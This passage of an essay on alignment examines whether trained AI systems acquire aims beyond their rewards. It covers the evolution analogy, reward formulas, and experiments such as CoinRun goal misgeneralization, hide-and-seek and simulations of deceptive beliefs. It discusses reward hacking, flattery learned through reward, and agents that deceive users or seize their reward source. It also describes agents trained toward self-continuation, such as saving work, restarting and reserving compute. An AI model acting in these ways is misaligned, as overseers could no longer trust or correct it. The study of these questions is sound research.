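*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) also compares training to the learning done in a lifetime. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second would make about 1.2 billion adjustments in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection makes one to the genome. AI developers put most of their computing into one long training run, with no outer process like natural selection. To recreate evolution's position, Pope argues, they would have to build an inner learner whose own objective left out what they wanted, give it billions of times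 more learning than the process that shaped it, and never intervene. He compares this to using landmines as a car's hubcaps. One reader replied that models that reason at great length about hard problems nearly meet these conditions. Such models do much of their work unsupervised, but their weights don't change as they reason, so they learn only in the way a person does by taking notes.

Another commenter on Pope's work preferred to compare training to evolution and the reading of a single conversation to a lifetime. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, compares AI companies to evolution and text prediction to the brain's prediction of sensory input. In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, one character defends selective breeding as another alternative analogy.

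| Comparison | In place of evolution | In place of inborn drives | In place of a lifetime's learning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Training | Whatever goal training instils | Nothing specific | The system may pursue a proxy that parts from the training objective in new conditions |
| Byrnes and Pope | Engineers' design work | The reward or other training signal | Training | The system's aims depend on what it experienced and what training rewarded |
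| Alexander | AI companies | Nothing specific | Prediction of the next word | The system's thoughts need not resemble its training task |
| Commenter on Pope | Training | Whatever training leaves in the weights | Reading one conversation | New aims vanish with the conversation unless something preserves them |

Premise 4 needs an instruction to correspond to an instinct, which it does only if training is compared with learning over a lifetime. The reward function, like hunger, exists before learning starts, and the system's aims develop from its experience of reward. If training is instead compared with evolution, the instruction corresponds to reproduction, and the argument is again about the first gap. Premise 4 therefore depends on the same comparison that Pope recommends for easing alarm.

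Writers who accept the comparison with evolution can still disagree about what it predicts. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* concludes that, as far as the comparison holds, AI systems should mostly do what developers selected them to do. The comparisons can also be true together. For example, a developer may write a reward that fails to capture what she wanted, and the system may then end up pursuing something other than that reward.

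### "It only predicts the next word"

Alexander argues that the common dismissal of language models, that they only predict the next word, confuses levels of explanation. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction, but a genome has no room for the vocabulary of a language or the face of one's mother, so it builds a brain that can learn them. According to a theory called predictive coding, one of the brain's most powerful ways of learning is to predict the next sensory input and adjust itself when it is wrong. AI companies likewise give a model an algorithm that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

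In Alexander's view, calling a language model a mere next-word predictor is like calling people mere survival-and-reproduction machines. Each phrase describes the process that shaped the thinking, not the thinking itself. A child learns addition partly because it helps her predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But when she does a sum, she is thinking about steps such as carrying the one, not about the teacher's next words or having descendants.

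He supports this with a study of how Anthropic's model Claude decides where to end a line of text. A line break is a token, so this decision is a case of predicting the next token. Researchers found that the model represents its position in the line as a point on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and that it rotates such curves to compare that position with the length of the line. Nobody could have worked out this method just from knowing that the model predicts the next token.

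Alexander admits that his comparison between reproduction and next-word prediction is slightly off. Reproduction belongs to the outer level, where evolution and AI companies operate, while next-word prediction belongs to the level of learning. The exact counterpart would be "humans only predict their next sensation", but fewer readers know that theory.

Alexander's argument is about how a system thinks, and a system can think in a new way without gaining a new goal. A pupil can do long division without thinking of sex or food and still be doing it only for praise. Similarly, a model could use any amount of strange geometry and still do nothing except continue text. But Alexander does refute the claim that a model *can't* have goals because its training objective doesn't include any.

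His levels also show why next-word prediction is a poor counterpart to hunger. An animal can predict where food is, but it goes to get the food because it is hungry. If a language model has anything like hunger, it is more likely to come from the rewards in post-training or from training text about hungry people.

### Ice cream and reward

Pope's best-known objection to the comparison with evolution is about ice cream, Yudkowsky's example of a taste that evolution did not select for. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that this taste needs no explanation beyond what reward does in any learning system. When someone eats ice cream, inborn circuits in the brain produce a reward, which makes the person more likely to eat it again.

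Pope treats ancient and modern humans as separate training runs of nearly the same design. The modern run includes ice cream, so people today acquire the taste for it during training, not after moving from the savannah to the supermarket. In the frightening stories about AI, by contrast, one system behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards. On Pope's view, developers only need to avoid rewarding bad behaviour to prevent the machine equivalent of a taste for ice cream.

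Critics replied that this amounts to advising developers to use a perfect reward. A brain has no mechanism that detects when ice cream is a mistake and cancels the pleasure, and developers, too, will sometimes reward things they would have rejected on reflection. A second reply was that designers choose a reward mechanism, not each individual reward. If a machine keeps learning after its release, it will encounter things its designers didn't foresee, and the mechanism will reward some of them, which puts the designers in the same position as evolution. Someone answered that designers could stop the machine from learning outside the laboratory, log anything unexpected it encountered, and retrain it later under supervision. Today's language models already fit part of this proposal, because their weights are frozen.

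Pope's objection leaves the first gap where it was, since people still don't want what selection favoured, however they came to like ice cream.

Pope's account counts against premise 3, at least for tastes. An observer who knew people's inborn rewards and what was on sale could have predicted the ice cream. But Pope accepts that people don't simply pursue reward. Most would refuse to press a button that would give them the greatest possible pleasure but kill someone they love, because they already care about that person. This is an example of the second gap within the comparison that Pope prefers. He expects the gap to stay fairly narrow. He thinks someone who grew up loving dogs would not use great power to create a world without them. That fits the retired chef, who still makes her sauces, better than it fits a monk who gives up what he once enjoyed.

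Byrnes prefers the same comparison but finds it less comforting. He imagines a designer who chose human drives 100,000 years ago. She had sensible reasons for making injuries hurt and sugar taste good, and she tested her design on the savannah. If she came back now, she would find people who avoid walking under ladders, take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them, and satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. She would have struggled to predict any of this, even though she chose every drive herself.

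### Five kinds of instruction

So far "instruction" has mostly meant a training signal. A rule in an ordinary computer program is different because the machine just carries it out. A thermostat that switches on the heating below 18 degrees won't later develop aims that its rule doesn't reveal. The difficulty is choosing the rule. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid robots to harm people, but, as Heylighen observes, people disagree about whether junk food, drugs or abortion count as harm.

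Designers may also choose a measurable substitute for what they want. Heylighen recalls Yudkowsky's story of a machine that is meant to maximise human happiness, measures it by counting smiles, and fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. Such a machine would be a disaster, but a bad example of the argument from instincts, because its aim would match its instruction exactly and anyone who read the instruction literally enough could have foreseen it.

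A training objective or a reward changes the model's weights rather than giving it something to obey, so the model can learn a proxy for the intended goal, as with the red doors. It can also learn reward hacking, which means raising its score without doing the job. Heylighen connects this with Campbell's law, that a measure becomes less reliable the more people use it as a target. The law is named after Donald Campbell, who also described vicarious selectors.

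A model's constitution is a document in which its developer sets out the principles it should follow. The model can read the constitution and take it into account, or, in a method Pope describes, a model can rewrite texts to follow the principles and then train on the results. A user's prompt influences the model only by being read, and that influence normally ends with the conversation.

A drive such as hunger contains no information about its role in reproduction, and nothing that early humans saw or heard told them about genes. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, early humans would therefore have needed inborn knowledge to want genetic success or nutrition itself. A language model is better placed than they were, since its training text can include plain statements of what its developers want.

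Understanding the purpose of an instruction can also make up for bad wording. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold too. A listener with ordinary human understanding would have known that he didn't mean to include food.

But a person or machine can know an aim without sharing it. Millions of people have learned about natural selection at school, and very few have responded by trying to have as many descendants as possible. Hubinger and colleagues describe a possible machine that understands its training objective perfectly but pursues it only as a means to some other goal. Premise 4 is therefore weakest for a prompt that the machine reads and follows, and strongest for a reward that shapes the machine over many attempts. Stating the aim clearly removes one cause of divergence, ignorance of what the designers wanted.

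### Culture first, reward afterwards

A baby has drives, such as wanting milk, long before it understands a word, and it learns about hymns, theorems and arguments over slavery years later. A language model is trained in the opposite order. It first learns from the writings of abolitionists and slaveholders, cooks and monks during pretraining, and developers reward it for being helpful only afterwards.

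Pretraining also shapes behavior in a way that human upbringing does not. Someone who watches a film villain threaten a witness learns what villains say, and usually feels no urge to say it. A language model that learns to predict the villain's next line can also write it, because it writes by the same operation it uses to predict. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes uses this difference to distinguish language models from machines built more like brains. When a language model takes a clever step towards some goal, it is nearly always because a human would write the same thing in similar circumstances, whereas a brain-like machine would take that step because of its past and present rewards.

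This undermines the parallel with premise 2, the claim that higher goals grew out of the drives. A language model can argue for the abolition of slavery without ever having felt sympathy, because people who did feel it wrote the arguments down. Nothing inside the machine had to grow from a drive into a higher goal.

Heylighen finds this reassuring. Asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly write something like "wrong", because authors mostly express values that their readers accept. He thinks such texts are highly unlikely to include plans for murder or theft. But crime fiction contains many such plans, and when a prompt reads like the opening of a thriller, a murder plot is a very likely continuation. Human writing includes both good and bad characters, so something has to select which ones a model produces.

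Reward does part of that selecting, and a standard formula shows how much it can change. As the optimist in *The Standard Analogy* explains, developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour. Let π₀(*x*) be the probability that the pretrained model gives reply *x*, and *r*(*x*) the reward for that reply. The developers look for new probabilities π that maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

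where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

π(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

so reward multiplies the probabilities that pretraining supplied. Suppose a user asks for an opinion of a business plan. A frank reply earns a reward of 1 and a flattering one earns 2. A string of nonsense that happens to fool the scoring program earns 3. With invented starting probabilities, the formula gives these results:

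| | Frank | Flattering | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| β = 1 | 46% | 53% | 0.5% |
| β = 0.2 | 1% | 66% | 33% |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

When the penalty is heavy, training mostly selects among things people already say, such as flattery, so studying human writing is a good way to predict the result. When the penalty is light, the flaw in the scoring program determines the result, and the model ends up doing something almost no human author ever did. An observer would then learn more by studying the reward.

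Davis's optimist argues that a little reinforcement learning is safe when a model's abilities come mainly from imitating people, but concedes that it would be more dangerous if they came from the reward. The pessimist answers that a model trained to look good will look good to its developers. The optimist's argument applies less well to the long runs of reinforcement learning that developers now also use to teach skills such as programming.

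### Preferences without a metabolism

Heylighen argues that machines lack instincts not only because users supply their goals, but also because a language model's preferences are acquired, while an organism's values are inherent. An animal short of water looks for some, but a language model would do nothing to prevent a power failure that shut it down. He thinks a robot body wouldn't change this, because a machine that occasionally recharges a battery is not constantly rebuilding itself as a living body must.

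He adds that people choose AI systems for their usefulness. Natural selection made animals compete for food and rank, but the market and the training process favour machines that please their users. He therefore considers servility the likelier fault, and mentions users whose delusions grew worse because a chatbot kept agreeing with them. Boudry and Friederich examine the same contrast in *The Selfish Machine*. Intelligent aliens would almost certainly have evolved by natural selection, so they might well share the human appetite for dominance, but optimists think machines can escape it.

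This is a good reason not to expect a machine to have the particular drives that animals have, but a weaker reason to expect it to have no drives at all. Heylighen himself describes reinforcement learning as a faster version of natural selection, in which successful responses survive and unsuccessful ones disappear. The economists' models of why animals value food for its own sake don't involve metabolism either. They require a process that selects and an individual that can't work out all the consequences of its actions.

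An agent that trains on long tasks can meet both conditions. Suppose a job takes 200 steps, each with a 1 percent chance of a crash that wipes out all the work, and the agent gets a reward only if it finishes without starting again. If it never saves its work, it will succeed about 13 percent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). If it saves after every step, it loses only the current step in a crash, and with a few spare steps allowed it will nearly always succeed. Reward will therefore strongly favour saving, even though the reward is not defined in terms of crashes and nothing in the machine can die. For the same reason, training could favour restarting a program that has stopped, or setting aside spare computing time.

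These habits would be about keeping the task going, which is different from fearing death. They might also be purely instrumental. One could test this by cancelling the job and seeing whether the agent still tries to protect it. If it does, training has produced something that works like a drive, because the habit persists when it no longer serves a purpose. Heylighen's power cut is a fair test of a chatbot that answers one question at a time, since training never rewarded the chatbot for staying active longer, but it is a less fair test of an agent trained on jobs lasting hours.

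The contrast between acquired preferences and inherent values also proves less than it seems, because the chef's love of sauces is acquired too. Heylighen argues that acquired preferences are important in machines. He estimates that there are more possible games of chess than particles in the universe, and about 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers. A system can't examine them all, so it needs a way to pick out what matters. Animals use values for this, and he says language models use patterns learned from human writing, which include human values.

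His point about frozen weights is harder to answer. If a conversation seems to upset a model or give it a new enthusiasm, deleting the record of the conversation removes every trace of the change. The chef, by contrast, changed a little with each evening's service, and after twenty years she was a different person. A model with frozen weights still has any lasting aims it acquired in training, and it can carry others forward in notes that it reads later, but otherwise it starts each job in the same state.

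### Starting from mammalian emotions

If language models have culture without drives, a designer might try to add the drives. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, proposed something close to this before language models became widespread. They divide human values into those shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they use the seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven identified, mainly in the older parts of the brain: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

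Sarma and Hay suggest giving a machine a rough version of these values and letting it refine them by watching people. Their main tool is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour. With a good starting guess, the machine needs fewer examples and so has fewer chances to do harm as it learns. They imagine a household robot that knows meat is nutritious but doesn't know that the family loves its cat, and cooks the cat for dinner. A robot that already assumed people form attachments would have less to learn.

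Sarma and Hay also hope that shared emotions underlie many disputes. For example, one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, but the first likes spice and the second likes noodles, so both are happy with Thai. They suggest that the cultural part of human values might then develop as the machine studied books, films and the news. They allow that a machine might find some old customs pointless once it had solved the problems that gave rise to them.

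The proposal can mean two things. A machine could start out assuming that *people* feel rage, fear and grief, which would help it understand them. Or it could have those emotions itself, as when Sarma and Hay describe building a system "around a core mammalian goal structure". Few people would want a household robot that could become enraged. The second version is also hard to reconcile with a principle they quote from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a machine should have no purpose of its own and no inborn desire to protect itself, because fear is largely a desire to protect oneself.

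The second version would also recreate the human situation that makes premise 3 plausible. With the same seven emotional systems throughout recorded history, people have built monasteries and armies, and have both defended and abolished slavery. A machine that started from mammalian emotions and developed its own culture might arrive at values that people recognise, but the emotions alone would not determine which ones. In the first version, the machine keeps asking living people what they want, so it has less need to repeat their history.

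## Experiments with simple learning agents

Nobody has a complete list of human drives, so it is hard to say how far anyone's aims have moved away from them. In a simulated world, a researcher writes the reward and can compare it directly with what the agents do. These agents are far simpler than rats or people, but they offer the clearest tests of both gaps.

### Creatures that inherited their values

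Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether creatures could learn if natural selection was their only feedback. Their simulated creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each creature had two small neural networks. The evaluation network turned whatever the creature sensed into a number for how good its situation was, and genes fixed this network's weights for life. The action network chose which way to move. Genes set its starting weights, but whenever a move raised the evaluation, the creature became more likely to repeat it in similar circumstances. Creatures with enough energy reproduced, with occasional mutations.

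The experimenters did not program the creatures to treat food as good. Creatures born rating food as bad tended to learn to avoid it and starve, so selection favoured those born rating it as good. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, followed closely by those that only learned. Those that only evolved did much worse.

In early generations, nearly all the creatures inherited the same liking for being near food, while their inherited initial behavior varied because they could learn to improve it. In later generations, creatures were born heading for food, and the genes for liking it began to vary. Selection had preserved the liking only while the creatures needed it to learn. Once they inherited the right behavior, inheriting the wrong preference did them little harm. An observer who saw them walk to their food could not have told whether they still valued it.

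The original chapter gave no statistical tests and left out many of its settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the chapter's simulated world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of creature. Each trial ended when the last creature died or after 2,000 steps.

| Creatures with neural networks | Average length of trial |
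|---|---|
| Evolve and learn | 1,075 steps |
| Only learn | 1,015 steps |
| Keep fixed random weights | 905 steps |
| Wander at random | 864 steps |
| Only evolve | 837 steps |

Creatures that both evolved and learned did best again, but only by 6 percent over those that only learned, and creatures that only evolved did worse than creatures that wandered about. The available hardware limited runs to 2,000 steps, which may have given evolution too little time. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the networks with short lists of if-then rules. Rule-based creatures that only learned lasted 1,149 steps on average, longer than neural creatures that both evolved and learned. In these runs, the kind of learner mattered more than whether selection had tuned its values.

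Ackley and Littman's creatures also had an easy task, because they could sense their own health and energy, which determined whether they survived and reproduced. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, removed this help. One of their worlds has sixteen situations, each a string of four digits that are either 0 or 1, and every action flips one digit. Situations with exactly two 1s raise fitness, and those with three or four lower it, but nothing in the string indicates these effects to the agent. In some of their simulations, the agents still evolved inborn evaluations accurate enough to learn from.

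These evaluations were also wrong in systematic ways, and the errors often improved the agents' behaviour. This fits Samuelson and Swinkels' model, in which a taste for food makes up for an animal's mistaken beliefs. Batali and Grundy also argue that at least one evaluation must be inborn, because learning needs an evaluation to guide it, and an earlier evaluation must have guided the learning of any later one.

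### The best reward for a limited learner

An engineer who builds a learning agent can choose its reward deliberately. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward the engineer should choose, and their question became known as the optimal reward problem. In symbols:

r\* = argmax over *r* in *R* of E[*F*(*h*)], where *e* ~ *P* and *h* ~ ⟨*A*(*r*), *e*⟩

*R* is the set of candidate rewards, and *r* is one of them. *A*(*r*) is the agent *A* when it learns from *r*. The environment *e* is drawn from a probability distribution *P*. The history *h* is everything that happens to the agent in its lifetime there, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that history, which the agent never observes. E is the average over environments and lifetimes. Solving the problem means running the agent through many lifetimes with each candidate reward and averaging the fitness. The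 best reward, r\*, is the candidate with the highest average.

Singh and colleagues tested the obvious choice of reward, one the agent receives exactly when its fitness rises, in a small grid world with two boxes that could contain food. Only eating increased the agent's fitness. In one version the boxes held food throughout the agent's life, and in another they were empty for the first half. In the second version, the best reward also made the agent value open boxes, though opening a box did not increase its fitness.

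A calculation with invented numbers shows why. An agent lives for 1,000 steps. At first it opens a box by accident once every 20 steps. After ten rewarded openings this becomes a habit, and the agent then opens a box every second step and eats whatever is inside.

| Reward for | Meals if food is there from the start | Meals if food arrives at step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 410 | 160 |
| Opening boxes as well | 410 | 250 |

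If food is there from the start, both agents have the habit by step 200 and do equally well. If food comes late, the agent that values only eating learns nothing in the first half of its life and does not have the habit until step 700. The other agent practises on empty boxes during that time, which would look pointless to an observer, and can eat as soon as the food arrives.

An agent that knew the food was coming would not need the enthusiasm. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) make the general point that a designer can help an agent with limited abilities by giving it rewards that differ from the designer's own goal. The economists' models of evolved utility assume the same kind of limitation.

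In another test world, fitness again depended only on eating, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and the best rewards made it value drinking too. Barto (2010) describes a way to find such rewards without trying every candidate. The method starts with a random reward and repeatedly changes it in whichever direction raises fitness. It found rewards that worked well in both the world with boxes and the one with hunger and thirst.

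The agent's interest in boxes, which looks a little like curiosity, is an example of the first gap, between fitness and what the agent finds rewarding from birth. The search put this interest into the reward, so the agent did not develop it from a liking for food. The experiment therefore counts against premise 1, that the basic drives are few, more than it supports premise 2, that higher goals grew out of them. The extra drive was also predictable, since someone who knew how the agent learned and when the food would arrive could have worked out that a liking for boxes would increase its fitness.

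### Hide-and-seek

In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment in which agents developed inventive strategies from a simple reward. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes, walls and ramps. At each step the hiders gained a point if the seekers could see none of them and lost a point if the seekers could see any. The seekers' score was the reverse. Seekers had to stay still at the start of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. No agent received points for touching a box or a ramp.

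| Games played, roughly | What the agents began to do |
|---|---|
| From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps away and lock them in place before building |
| 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
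| Later still | Hiders lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. Seekers could ride boxes because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the floor, so a seeker on top of a box could grip it and carry it along. A reward that never changed could keep producing new behaviour because each successful strategy gave the other team a new problem.

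But every strategy in the table is a way to see or to avoid being seen. Anyone who had read the scoring rule could have predicted that the seekers would get better at finding hiders, though probably not that they would do it by riding boxes. Similarly, a weak chess player facing a strong one can predict the loss but not the moves.

Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks, such as counting objects or building to a plan, with a new reward for each. In three of the five, these agents learned faster and scored higher than agents trained in other ways, which suggests that some skills carried over. But because the new rewards gave the agents new goals, the results are not evidence that they had come to value building for its own sake. The hiders would have shown a new aim only if they had kept building shelters when it no longer helped them hide.

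In later work, agents trained on equally simple rewards developed more complex ways of earning them. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to survive by foraging in arenas that differed every time. The agents explored systematically, remembered patches of food and planned ahead without a built-in planning mechanism. The researchers needed methods from neuroscience to detect this, because a record of the rewards would not have revealed it. So even when an agent has picked up no new aim, a complete description of its reward can leave out most of what is going on inside it.

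### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the standard example of an agent that pursues something other than its reward. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through levels that a program generates. The agent earned its reward by touching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. The researchers then put the coin in random places.

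The agent jumped over pits and dodged enemies as well as before, so it was not simply confused, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system in new conditions competently pursues an aim that matched the intended one only during training.

Stuart Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2023 that a standard agent got the relocated coin about 59 percent of the time, though an agent that isn't seeking coins will still run into many of them on its way to the right. They raised the figure to 72 percent with a method that generates alternative interpretations of the original reward, without giving the agent any new rewards. Langosco and colleagues used a simpler remedy. They moved the coin in only about 2 percent of the training levels, and the agents ignored it much less often.

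This experiment is a real version of the imaginary maze with red doors, with the right-hand end of the level in place of the colour red. An observer who knew only the reward would have predicted an agent that looks for coins. An observer who had also seen the training levels could have predicted that the agent would either look for coins or head for the right-hand end, and could have found out which was right by watching it play a few levels with the coin in the middle. For these agents, the low-level instruction alone was a poor guide to the later aim, but it was a much better one when combined with knowledge of the training conditions.

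In another of their experiments, an agent behaved much like Mill's miser, pursuing a means past the point where it was useful. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went on collecting keys it could never use, sometimes before it had opened the last chests.

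Whether this is a second gap depends on whether the agent would have kept seeking extra keys if training had continued. The agent was no longer learning during the test, so it resembles the chimpanzee that works eagerly for a token just after the food has stopped. With more training in which keys were plentiful, it would probably have stopped seeking the extra ones because they earned no reward, whereas the miser keeps loving money however often he finds that more of it brings him nothing.

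In the same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described another case, this one involving copying. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained with a partner that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and lost points. People make a similar mistake when they copy an admired hunter's charms along with his arrows, though it usually does them less harm.

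### Is one reward enough?

Hide-and-seek suggests that a simple reward can produce complicated abilities. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues, 2021) proposes more generally that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. A squirrel trying to eat as much as possible needs to see nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from finding them. A robot trying to keep a kitchen clean needs perception, dexterity and some understanding of the people who make the mess. On this view, a good enough learner in a rich enough world will acquire such abilities in pursuit of its reward, so nobody has to build them in separately.

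Singh also worked on the optimal reward problem, which complements the reward-is-enough hypothesis. The squirrel's reward is food rather than descendants, so someone or something has already chosen a reward that suits a squirrel's limitations. *Reward is enough* takes that reward as given and explains the means of obtaining it. If the hypothesis is right, much of what looks like a second gap is a growing set of means to the original end.

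Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022, in *Scalar reward is not enough*, that a single number is a poor basis for rewarding an agent that has to balance several aims. One of the paper's points, as Brennan and colleagues summarise it, is that even if some single reward would produce the right behaviour, a designer might have to know the right trade-offs before writing it down.

It is also hard to say what would count against the hypothesis. For almost any behaviour, one can invent a reward that the behaviour maximizes, just as Mill could count anything a person wanted as part of that person's happiness. One could then explain the monk's vow by saying that he finds holiness rewarding. The hypothesis has more content if the reward is fixed beforehand, as it is in a simulation. CoinRun, where the agent runs past its reward, would be a counterexample if the hypothesis covered agents that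 had stopped learning. But Silver and his co-authors have in mind agents that keep learning, and a CoinRun agent that kept learning would have found out that reaching the end of the level no longer brought a reward.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who both helped write *Reward is enough*, returned to the idea in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. If a user asked for help getting fit, for example, the system would turn heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward. For help learning Spanish, it could use exam results. Users could also say how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the reward. They think this would let people correct a bad reward gradually, so that a system told to make paperclips would get a different reward once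 people showed concern, well before it had used up the Earth's resources.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that Silver and Sutton's remedy leaves the hard part of the problem unsolved. An agent that learns from users' satisfaction can learn to please them while they are in control, but a capable one could get more reward by deceiving them or taking over the source of the reward. The concerned people in the paperclip example would then be an obstacle to it. The remedy seems adequate for a fitness coach that can only send messages, because a user who is getting blisters can complain and the reward can change. It becomes weaker as the agent becomes able to influence who complains and who hears the complaints. Continued learning would correct the CoinRun agent's mistake by making its behavior fit its reward more closely, which is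 an improvement only if the reward is right.

### Copies that share one fate

In most of these experiments, an agent earns its own reward. But companies often run many copies of one model, and what is best for a single copy may be bad for the copies as a group. Brennan and colleagues use a lineage to represent such a group. The lineage does best when 80 percent of its members take one action and 20 percent take another. The more common action completes a task, and the rarer one obeys a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task.

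Suppose each copy that takes the rewarded action leaves two copies and the others leave none. Of five typical generations, four reward the task and one rewards the rule. If a share *f* of the copies does the task and the rest follow the rule, the lineage multiplies by 2*f* in each of those four generations and by 2(1 − *f*) in the other.

| Share doing the task | How often a copy succeeds | Size after five generations, starting from 1 |
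|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 68% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.1 |
| 99% | 79% | 0.3 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

The success rate in the second row is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Each copy does better as more of them choose the task, but the lineage starts to suffer once the share passes 80 percent, because growth multiplies and a single disastrous generation can cancel several good ones. In general, if the environment rewards the task with probability *p* and each success leaves *m* copies, the long-run growth rate is

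log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

which is highest when *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), and so when *f* = *p*.

The result depends on every copy facing the same conditions. If conditions varied independently between copies, losses in some places would offset gains in others, and all the copies should do the task. If they all face the same conditions only half the time, the best share to do the task is 88 percent. The result also requires that unsuccessful copies leave nothing behind and that there are very many copies, since a small group can die out by chance. Brennan and colleagues state these limits, and add that their agents can only do the task or obey the rule. A real assistant could also ask what the user meant.

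They also trained small neural networks on the problem. Each network received two numbers, the stakes of the task and the stakes of the rule. In 60 of the 144 combinations, people never rewarded the task. Some networks learned to predict which action people would reward. Others learned by REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earned it a reward. Some networks of each kind also kept retraining on their whole history, while the rest learned only from the latest event.

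After 20,000 generations, the predicting networks that rehearsed were very close to the human frequencies. The REINFORCE networks, with or without rehearsal, moved towards always choosing the action that usually won. That policy is best for a single copy, but it wipes out the lineage the first time the other action wins. Both kinds of network had received the same information, so an observer would have needed to know the training method as well as the rewards to predict what they would do.

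The networks then spent 3,000 generations in a test environment that rewarded only the task. In situations where people had never rewarded the task, the predicting networks that rehearsed came to break the rule 12 percent of the time on average. Those that did not rehearse were already breaking it more than 97 percent of the time after meeting each situation three or four times. A REINFORCE network that rehearsed kept obeying the rule every time.

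Before the test environment, the researchers had also raised the stakes of the task to twice the highest value the networks had met in training. The REINFORCE networks with rehearsal had never broken the rule at familiar stakes, but at these higher stakes they broke it with a probability of 69 percent. As with CoinRun, perfect behavior in training did not guarantee the same behavior outside it.

These networks are tiny, and Brennan and colleagues leave open whether language models behave the same way. Their agents also keep the same two objectives throughout rather than acquiring new ones, and experience changes only how they choose when the two conflict. That is still relevant to premise 4, since a designer who tells a machine to do its job and follow the rules has not told it what to do when it can't do both.

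Such a lineage learns whatever the environment rewards, which may differ from what people would approve of if they knew everything. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates selection when the two differ. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has a score for how good it looks on a test and a true value for how much good or harm it does. Models with higher scores leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well and does harm, though nothing in the simulation intends to deceive.

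In the simplest version, if the correlation between score and value is ρ, a randomly chosen belief is deceptive with probability

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

which is 25 percent when the test is worthless and about 10 percent when ρ is 0.8. As Eicher raised ρ from 0 to 1, the average true value after selection rose from −0.03 to 0.40. The average test score hardly changed, staying between 0.39 and 0.43. A developer who saw only the scores could not have told the good outcome from the bad one.

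In another version, one belief in ten was deceptive, meaning that it scored as well as the best beliefs but did harm. After selection, 32 percent of the remaining beliefs were deceptive. Changing the selection pressure made little difference to the final results. Deception fell significantly, without a loss in test scores, only when Eicher let the models mutate, kept revising the questions and made the evaluators better at recognising true value as the simulation went on.

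## What trained language models show

Language models are harder to interpret than these small agents, because they learned from text in which people flatter, scheme, keep promises and take vows. When a model does something its developers did not ask for, it may have acquired a new goal, as the chef did, or it may only have found a new means to something that training already rewarded. It may also have picked up a shallow habit, such as choosing whichever option comes first, or be imitating the people whose writing it learned from.

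These explanations make different predictions. Behaviour that is a means to another goal should disappear once it stops working. A habit should depend on details that are irrelevant to any goal. Imitation should resemble something people write, even if no reward favoured it. A new goal should show up in many situations, and the model should put some effort into achieving it.

### Insecure code

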